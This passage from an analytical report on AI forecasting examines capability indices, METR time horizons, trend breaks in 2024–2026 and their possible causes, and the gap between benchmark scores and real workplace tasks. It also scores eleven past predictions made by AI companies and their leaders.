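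Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared, because other models were scored on both benchmarks. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so the method does not force capability to rise in a straight line.

The ECI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To make the scores easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons and found that the scores predicted time horizons fairly well ($R^2 = 0.85$). By their conversion, a gain of 14 ECI points corresponds to a time horizon about nine times as long.

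A single number also leaves out differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The scores also change as new results come in. GPT-5.2's score rose from 152.0 in one version of Epoch AI's data to 153.3 in a later one.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with about 230 software tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. It times engineers on them and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

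Each model then tries each task, typically eight times. METR (2026) fits a curve to the results that one can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours when $\beta$ is 1 but about 71 minutes when $\beta$ is 0.6.

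To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of $h$ against release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

### The break of 2024

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the speed-up at 90% and dated it to April 2024, before any reasoning model was out. It also found a 40% speed-up in time horizons, starting that October. Both analyses show a clear acceleration, but its size and date depend on how one fits the trend lines.

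METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Early in 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found much faster growth among recent models, close to tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates for several leading models, and the doubling times in the last column follow from them:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
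| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

### Testing curves the way a forecaster would use them

Someone who suspects a trend break can always draw a bend through the last few points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test, a form of hindcasting that anyone with a few years of data can copy:

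1. Choose several candidate curves. Epoch AI used eight: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that may have one bend, and five curves that steepen at different rates. The fastest of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a particular date.
2. Hide everything after an early date, which for the ECI was June 2024. Fit each curve to what remains and forecast the hidden points.
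3. Reveal one more point, refit every curve and forecast again. Continue until the data run out.
4. Compare the curves by the typical size of their errors over a horizon fixed in advance. Epoch AI chose six months.
5. Repeat the comparison with some of the data left out. If a rival then beats the winner in at least 5% of the trials, treat the two as roughly tied.

Epoch AI also ran the test on four versions of each dataset. One contained only models that set a record, and another contained only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same.

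Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves forecast individual measures almost as well, so the future rate of progress remained uncertain.

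The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Epoch AI built it from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that the trend didn't speed up because companies haven't aimed much reinforcement learning at this kind of restricted work. Alternatively, the data may cover too short a period to reveal a break, since they include only about a year of models from before reasoning models. If the first explanation is right, the faster trend applies mainly to mathematics and programming.

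The test's candidates were chosen partly in hindsight. Nobody outside the companies could have proposed a separate line for reasoning models in June 2024, because none had been released. The test shows which description of the past forecasts best, but it overstates how well anyone would have forecast at the time.

It is still better evidence than a close fit to past data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's data and predicted a plateau in the near future. It compared its models by their errors on the data used to fit them, and the S-shaped version had by far the lowest error. The paper acknowledges that its model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning occurs. Between early February and June, the best ECI score rose from 156 to 162, faster than the 14-point trend.

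### How robust are time horizons?

Critics have reanalysed METR's chart for much of 2026. In March, METR itself reviewed how much each modelling choice matters. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human timings more closely. The table combines both sets of results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
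| Different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower | METR |
| Private tasks only, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% lower (12 hours to 7) | METR |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, anywhere from 0 to 60% | METR |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Systematic error as large as the spread between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

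Better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which extended it further into long tasks. This kind of problem most affects models whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks, because no task is longer than 30 hours.

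The doubling time is much more stable. It moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The reason is simple. Suppose the true horizon is related to the measured one by

$$h_{\text{true}} = k\,h^{\gamma}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log h_{\text{true}} = \log k + \gamma \log h$. If METR has misjudged all the human times by the same factor, only $k$ changes, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length, so that $\gamma$ differs from 1. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for without more data from METR. With $\gamma = 1.2$, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true doubling time of 3 months.

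A stable doubling time doesn't mean that each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, estimates task difficulty without assuming a fixed relationship between difficulty and length. It finds that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then rises steadily. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the range where difficulty hardly changes, so the acceleration since o1 may be larger when measured by difficulty than by hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

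### The breaks of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's loss series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two joined lines to it, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss steepened from 0.022 to 0.156, a ratio of 7.1. At these rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after February (about 0.12) than in the three years before (about 0.07). The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

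Anthropic's loss, which Kaplan published on 4 December, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat.

Anthropic's clearer break is in its internal index, AECI. METR estimated that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and a comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is difficult to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

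Neither the public ECI nor the MCI, METR's own capability index, shows a matching break in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI's method alongside time horizons.

### Rival explanations

#### AI is speeding up AI research

METR thinks AI's contribution to research is probably the main reason Anthropic's progress is still so fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what this would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in this assessment and saw only its public version.

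Overall progress depends on training compute and on research that makes better use of it. Suppose research supplied a share $r$ of the old growth rate and compute keeps growing as before. For total growth to double, research progress must speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1+r}{r}$$

The required speed-up in research is threefold if research supplied half of the old growth and 2.5-fold if it supplied two thirds. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI doesn't increase. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12.

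The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak support, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. If AI is the cause, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve, unless experiments or ideas become a bottleneck.

#### Delayed improvements arrived together

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's break, arguing that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI could then quickly train larger models with computing power it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left enough time for another very large run.

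gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim that it is definitely true. It fits the timing well and explains why OpenAI's loss was so flat beforehand. It also makes a different prediction: the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

#### Reinforcement learning reached companies at different times

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, notes that the ECI break of 2024 was really a break at OpenAI, which then held most of the records. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. Each company therefore had one speed-up of about twofold, and the later one may simply be Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning.

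Epoch AI's public scores are broadly consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025 and by 22 points a year from then until June 2026. OpenAI's standard models gained about 12 points a year both from o1 to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. But its more expensive Pro versions gained 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026, so whether OpenAI's progress sped up depends on which models one counts. Uncertainty in the scores alone could change Anthropic's 22 points a year by about five in either direction.

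A new and larger family of models may explain part of the change at Anthropic. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fits the data quite well. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone.

#### The measurements changed

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the records forecasters use and found that new versions of a benchmark didn't always keep the same scale, evaluation methods changed, and many data points came from a few sources. The ECI and time horizons can therefore share an error, which makes their agreement about 2024 less reassuring.

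Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's loss series may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the company splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

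#### Why the loss broke its trend and the indices didn't

METR offered a possible answer on 5 December 2026, in a research note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens to improve their answers. The ECI and the MCI reflect both abilities because they let models use tokens flexibly, while pretraining loss reflects only how well models predict text.

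Suppose, using invented numbers, that before 2026 OpenAI gained 12 index points a year from better use of tokens and 2 from better pretraining, and that it now gains 5 and 9 respectively. The loss curve would bend sharply, but the index would still rise by 14 points a year. METR could test this idea by giving old and new models the same small token budget, since the index should then show a break too.

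No single explanation covers all the breaks. OpenAI measures loss before reinforcement learning begins, so the spread of reinforcement learning can't directly explain the drop in loss. A backlog at OpenAI is the most likely main cause of that drop, but it can't explain faster progress at Anthropic. AI-assisted research could have contributed to both breaks, but the best evidence for it is redacted, and the cause of the break at Anthropic remains unresolved.

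### How far ahead the trends could be trusted

Simple hindcasts give a rough answer. Each row below extends a trend from its latest point. In the ECI rows, the trend runs through two record-setting models. Those rows use scores that Epoch AI calculated later, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different numbers.

| Trend | Starting point | Months ahead | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
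| ECI, GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 10 | 132 | 147 |
| ECI, o1-mini to GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | 162 | 162 |
| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | December 2024 | 8 | 1.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | December 2024 | 14 | 2.6 hours | 12 hours |
| Time horizon, o1 to GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| OpenAI's loss, 2022–2025 rate | February 2026 | 9 | Fall of 0.02 | Fall of 0.12 |

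The forecast in the second row was exactly right partly by luck, since other reasonable choices of models give forecasts up to four points too low. Even so, the ECI and the time horizon were predictable six to ten months ahead while their trends held. When a trend broke, forecasts over similar periods were off by 15 ECI points or a factor of two in time horizon. After 14 months, the time horizon forecast was off by a factor of almost five. That error is just inside the 95% range from the random-walk formula with five yearly changes and an estimated volatility of 0.5.

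The trends in the ECI and OpenAI's loss have each broken once in roughly four years, and the trend in the time horizon once in about seven. If that continues, the chance of a break in any given year is around one in five, though this is a guess from a few related events. Forecasts can reasonably assume that the current slope will hold for the next six to ten months, but those looking three or more years ahead should treat a break as at least about as likely as not.

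The forecasts in the table with large errors were all too low, but that reflects a short period in which companies found a new training method and greatly increased their spending. A long, steady trend gave little assurance that it would continue. The time horizon had doubled every seven months for about five years before it sped up, and OpenAI's loss had declined slowly for more than three years before its trend broke.

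## Whether benchmark trends carry over to real work

Even a correct forecast of the ECI or the time horizon doesn't show how much work a model can take over. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how often AI agents finish the tasks employees give them. The success rates are far lower than the benchmark trends suggest, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

### What benchmarks leave out

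Tasks at work often lack the full instructions and automatic answer checks that benchmark tasks usually have. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay on how consistently models perform, describes Human-in-Loop-Bench, a test that measures the effect of unclear instructions. It uses coding and database tasks in which some of the information is missing or muddled, and models can recover it by asking a simulated user. In the first results, models solved roughly 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given full information, and 4–24% when they had to ask for some of it.

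Most scores are also a poor measure of consistency. On TaxBench, which uses real tax questions, GPT-5.5 Pro was right about 78% of the time, but it got only 29% of the tasks right five times out of five. This matches the result if every task had a 78% chance of success on each attempt ($0.78^5 \approx 29\%$), so almost any task could fail on a given attempt, and a tax firm would have to check everything. On a banking support test, GPT-5.5 succeeded 37% of the time and passed 21% of the tasks four times out of four. If every task had the same 37% chance, it would have passed only 2% of them all four times. A bank could therefore give the model only the tasks it handles dependably.

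Benchmark tasks can also resemble what companies train models to do. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original chart relied on 14 tasks in one important range of task lengths. Descriptions of the candidate tasks were public, and most involved cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning engineering, which are skills that companies deliberately train.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but these grades are too coarse to give a doubling time.

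### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI explained its method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded in their sessions with researchers. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. It counted anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

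OpenAI published newer figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The first two rows below show how often agents succeeded without human intervention, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other rows come from fitting METR's success curve, $p(t) = 1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$, to those rates, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range.

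| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Steepness $\beta$ | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% time horizon, $h$ | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they are extrapolated to tasks of about 15 minutes from a curve fitted to tasks of two hours or more. OpenAI's task mix also changed, so the success rates may have risen partly because researchers got better at choosing what to delegate.

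The success of OpenAI's agents varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

Google's internal 80% horizon is about 9 minutes, judging by a comparison described below. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though it says some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

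An agent that often fails can still be useful. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents, though the choice was hypothetical.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used the internal data to challenge benchmark-based forecasts. Naam converted the models' ECI scores into METR time horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, were 111 and 114.

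Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table, so Naam seems to have read the data fairly. The ratio of 33 is a better guide than 133 because it compares benchmark and internal results for the same models.

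#### Are the two horizons comparable?

The benchmark and internal horizons may be based on people with different familiarity with the work. METR mostly timed engineers who were new to the task, while OpenAI estimated how long "a human" would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee who already knows the code, the same work counts as a much shorter task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the code's maintainers. Adjusting for a difference that large would reduce the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold.

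The results also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If March was typical, agents succeeded at more than 26% of those tasks with or without help, at least twice the unaided rate. A manager willing to answer questions would find the agents more capable than the unaided horizon suggests.

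#### Impossible tasks

Employees sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could complete as described, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. METR tries to remove flawed tasks from its suite. If a share $q$ of real tasks is impossible, the observed success rate is

$$p_{\text{observed}}(t) = (1-q)\,p(t)$$

If a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. Dividing OpenAI's October rates by $1-q$ and fitting the curve again gives the horizons for the tasks that are possible:

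| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Naam's ratio of 33 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 33 |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 21 |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 12 |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours | 7 |

This calculation assumes that impossible tasks are equally common at every length. Their true share is unknown, and OpenAI may already have excluded some of them as uncertain outcomes. But the calculation shows that an 80% horizon is a fragile measure of real work, while the 50% horizon changes much less.

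#### The other objections

In an addendum, Naam answers three objections from critics, including one about impossible tasks and another that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Replacing the ECI would probably change little. In a report on METR's November update, Faisal writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is between 4 and 10 hours for values of $\beta$ from 0.6 to 1. Naam's ratios imply about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models, well within that range.

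The other objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam says he used little of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he urges it to do so. Anthropic has published one broad measure, the share of its research and development that Claude led, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, and it can't be converted into a time horizon.

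OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, so there is clearly a gap, but its size is much less certain. Naam's ratio drops from 33 to about 2.5 if METR's human times are five times too long for this comparison and a fifth of OpenAI's tasks are impossible.

For a forecast, it matters more whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap means that real work lags the benchmark by about 18 months, and a widening gap means that the lag grows. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and OpenAI's 80% horizon supports this. The 50% horizon supports it only weakly, since its doubling time of five months isn't much longer than 3.6. The data cover only seven months and a changing mix of tasks, so they can't settle the question.

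### Realistic tests and controlled trials

Some newer tests are meant to reproduce whole projects. AA-Briefcase uses long assignments designed by industry experts in fields such as banking operations and product management. The highest score listed for it in *AI's Reliability Gap* is 3%, by Claude Fable 5.

Results also depend on what a test counts as success. On SusVibes, a set of 200 tasks from open-source Python projects, Claude Fable 5, working through the coding tool Cursor, scored 72.6% for code that worked but only 29% for code that was also secure. A company that can't release insecure code would get much less from the model than it might expect from the 72.6% score.

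The best-known controlled study of AI's effect on developers, a randomised trial METR published in July 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. In it, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, some with AI and some without. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought it had saved them 20%.

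In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers who had also taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but that trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them.

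A large increase in coding activity can lead to a much smaller increase in finished products. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a 2026 study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 developers on GitHub, which found that coding agents raised coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. The study found no appreciable effect on how much people used apps.

### Converting a benchmark forecast into a work forecast

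Suppose a model has a 50% benchmark horizon of 40 hours, and someone forecasts 400 hours in a year's time, roughly what a doubling every 3.6 months would give. An employee spends half the week on three-hour tasks that an agent could attempt. The forecast takes four steps:

1. **Convert the benchmark horizon into a work horizon.** For OpenAI, the current ratio is about 40 to 2.2, or 18. It would reach about 35 in a year if it kept widening at the pace implied by the two doubling times. A middle value of 25 gives a work horizon of 16 hours.
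2. **Find the success rate.** With $\beta = 0.66$, the agent succeeds at 75% of three-hour tasks, up from 45% today.
3. **Subtract the cost of checking.** Suppose checking takes a share $c$ of the time the task would normally take, and the employee redoes every failed task from scratch. The share of time saved is then $1 - [c + (1-p)] = p - c$. If $c$ is 20%, that is 55%, up from 25% today.
4. **Multiply by the share of the week.** Half the week gives a saving of about 28% of working time, up from 12% today.

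A tenfold rise in the benchmark horizon therefore slightly more than doubles the time saved. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The range for the benchmark forecast is close to the one-year range from the random-walk formula with a known volatility of 0.5, and the other ranges are guesses.

| Input | Central value | Values tried | Working time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
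| Benchmark horizon in a year | 400 hours | 133 or 1,200 hours | 20% or 33% |
| Benchmark-to-work ratio | 25 | 60 or 10 | 21% or 32% |
| Time spent checking | 20% | 40% or 10% | 18% or 33% |
| Share of week on suitable tasks | 50% | 25% or 75% | 14% or 41% |
| All four together | – | All unfavourable or all favourable | 1% or 61% |

The four inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the combined range is roughly 8% to 44%. The share of the week spent on suitable tasks has the largest effect, and no benchmark measures it. That share could also grow, because a longer work horizon would let the employee delegate longer tasks.

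An employer can replace some of these guesses with measurements. Testing an agent on 50 representative past tasks and grading the results by hand would estimate its current success rate to within about 14 percentage points, and timing the graders would show how long checking takes. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether gains at that workplace are keeping up with gains on the benchmark.

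## Companies' record as forecasters and what they publish

People outside an AI company can test its current agents on their own work, but not its unfinished models. To assess claims about those models, they can check how the company's earlier forecasts turned out and whether it publishes enough to show when it was wrong.

### Eleven forecasts and their results

The table lists public forecasts by leaders and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, or from the companies' official statements. Each predicts what AI would do or when a model would come out, with a deadline no later than early 2027. Eight come from *2025 in AI predictions*, whose compiler calls the list a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect impressive progress. The other three are well-known forecasts about Grok, AI-written code and OpenAI's research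 plans. People mostly remember and quote striking forecasts, so the share of these that came true isn't a base rate for all forecasts by company leaders.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, xAI (2024): AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Models beat people at some tasks and failed at others | Miss |
| Musk (July 2024): "Grok 3 end of year" | End of 2024 | xAI released it in February 2025 | Miss |
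| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (March 2025): "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | About half of merged code at Anthropic a month later | Miss |
| Amodei (same interview): in twelve months AI "may" be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | More than 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too vague |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (April 2025): AI will write "most of the code" for Meta's coding-agent projects in 12 to 18 months | October 2026 | No comparable figure from Meta | Not scored |
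| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic (2025): models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | 12-hour tasks at 50% success in February 2026 | Hit, at 50% success |
| OpenAI (October 2025): an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI declared the goal met | Hit, by its own measure |
| OpenAI (2025): "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Models solved open problems in mathematics | Hit, too cautious |
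| Musk (2025): superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | OpenAI's agents still fail alone at over half of 2–4 hour tasks | Open, almost certainly a miss |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft (2025): AI that acts over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Recent models finish benchmark tasks of about a working week | Open, probably a miss |
| Anthropic (March 2025): "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Not yet | Open |

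Six of the forecasts have results clear enough to score. Three were correct and three were too optimistic. Six forecasts are too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, but the details show how such forecasts go wrong and how hard they can be to score.

#### AI-written code

Amodei's 90% forecast is the best documented. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, scored it about seven months after the interview, generously assuming he meant only Anthropic's own code. Redwood estimated that AI wrote around 90% of the merged code (code that becomes part of a shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but about 50% across the company. Counting single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%. The estimate relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't fully check it.

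Other companies were much further from 90%. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the company's share at about 30%, according to Fortune (2026).

Redwood Research interprets "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. A sceptic who had given that outcome 75% would have scored better by

$$\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.35} \approx 1.1 \text{ bits}$$

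A one-bit difference means that one forecaster gave the true outcome twice the probability the other did. Amodei's forecast was a real miss but not an absurd one. Redwood Research expected the 90% mark to take 9 to 15 months, two to three times as long as Amodei's words implied. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026, 14 months after Amodei's forecast.

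The way Amodei judged his own forecast is more worrying than the fact that it was wrong. In October 2025 he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Many news reports included only the first answer. Redwood Research recommends trusting precise figures in Anthropic's official documents more than Amodei's remarks in interviews.

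Even if the 90% figure had been correct, it would have been easy to misread as a tenfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research guesses that engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much.

#### The research intern

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that OpenAI set its intern goal in a livestream, along with a second goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

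This definition sets no success rate. A system that finishes a three-day task one time in five could arguably qualify, and "human direction" could include the interventions that OpenAI's agents often needed. OpenAI may well be right that it met the goal as worded, but the wording made that fairly easy. For the 2028 goal, OpenAI could state now which tasks the system must complete, how often and with how much help.

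The same gap affects Schrittwieser's forecast, which was right at a 50% success rate but may have been wrong at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success, but probably between one and three hours at 80%.

#### Caution and vagueness

OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" was too low. The same statement put "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond, but The Rupture Brief reports that models began resolving open mathematical problems once OpenAI's loss reached about 0.76. A reader who discounted the forecast on the assumption that companies always exaggerate would have been even further off.

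Vague forecasts are harder to learn from. Zuckerberg also predicted that for one project, "in the next year probably … maybe half the development" would be done by AI, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Almost any outcome fits a forecast with both "probably" and "maybe" in it. Amodei's "may" has the same effect, although Redwood Research points out that people often leave the word out when they quote him, then blame him for a stronger prediction than he made.

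### The plan to register predictions

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI planned to register capability predictions before training, which would have fixed their wording and dates in advance. It doesn't seem to have done so publicly for GPT-4o, o1 or GPT-5, though it may have made some predictions internally. Pachocki's forecast of unnamed capabilities at a certain loss comes closest to such a prediction. The Rupture Brief reports that he considers pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027.

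Secrecy is a weak excuse, because a company can register a forecast without revealing it:

1. Before training, it writes down the measures, the central forecasts and the ranges.
2. It publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that anyone can recompute from the file but that reveals nothing about the contents if the company includes some random text.
3. It also publishes the number of forecasts in the file and a date for opening it.
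4. On that date it releases the file, and outsiders check that the hash matches and score every forecast.

Without the third step, a company could register ten different files and open only the most accurate one. If the company never wants to publish some of the contents, an outside evaluator could hold the file instead.

### How outside forecasters did

Some outsiders do register forecasts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted AI agents' benchmark scores for January 2026. They plotted the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, against release date and extended a straight line through them. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. When they tested this method on past data, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points.

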